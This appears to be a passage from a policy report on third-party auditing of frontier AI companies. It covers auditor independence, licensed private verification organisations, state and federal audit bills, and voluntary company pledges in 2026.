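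Instead of letting developers choose their auditors, a government could assign them and pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient so that it is chosen again, while one appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work. As evidence that independence matters, they cite a 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Auditors of Indian factories reported pollution more truthfully when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The checks would be harder to copy than the payment scheme, because the safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution.

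Auditors assigned to developers could still compete for licences and for a larger share of the assignments, which the government could award according to how well their work held up when officials re-examined a sample. They would then have a reason to improve their tests without having to please developers. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. In the meantime, they recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

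In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a successful partnership. FINRA is a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. It is good evidence that private oversight can work with public backing, but brokers don't choose between competing private regulators, so it doesn't show much about whether competition would help.

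Several of the people making these proposals have a stake in them. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in a regulatory market. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers and has turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

### Audit laws and pledges in December 2026

American legislators call these licensed private verifiers *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has gone furthest. A law it enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multiyear pilot that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely.

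A bill in Ohio takes a similar approach. Hadfield and Freedman explain that a developer that submitted to verification by a licensed IVO would get a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Fewer developers may join, because this is a smaller reward than the full protection Ball prefers. But a certificate granted too leniently would do less damage, because victims could still challenge it.

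California's SB 813 comes closer to Ball's proposal. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would protect developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Sources disagree on whether it passed. AI Frontiers says it failed in this year's session, but a report from September 2026 says it became law.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report to federal overseers. The requirement would stop developers from avoiding audits by staying out, as they can under a voluntary scheme. But AI Frontiers includes the bill among the proposals under which developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

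Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies also choose their own auditors. To rely on one of these audits, a regulator would have to find out what the auditor saw, what it took on trust and whether the company could have stopped it from publishing criticism.

Anthropic and OpenAI both made a more demanding pledge the same month, to admit embedded outside evaluators. The pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research showed that such access can uncover serious weaknesses in a company's monitoring. But a voluntary pledge gives a regulator no power to make evaluators verify the company's fixes.
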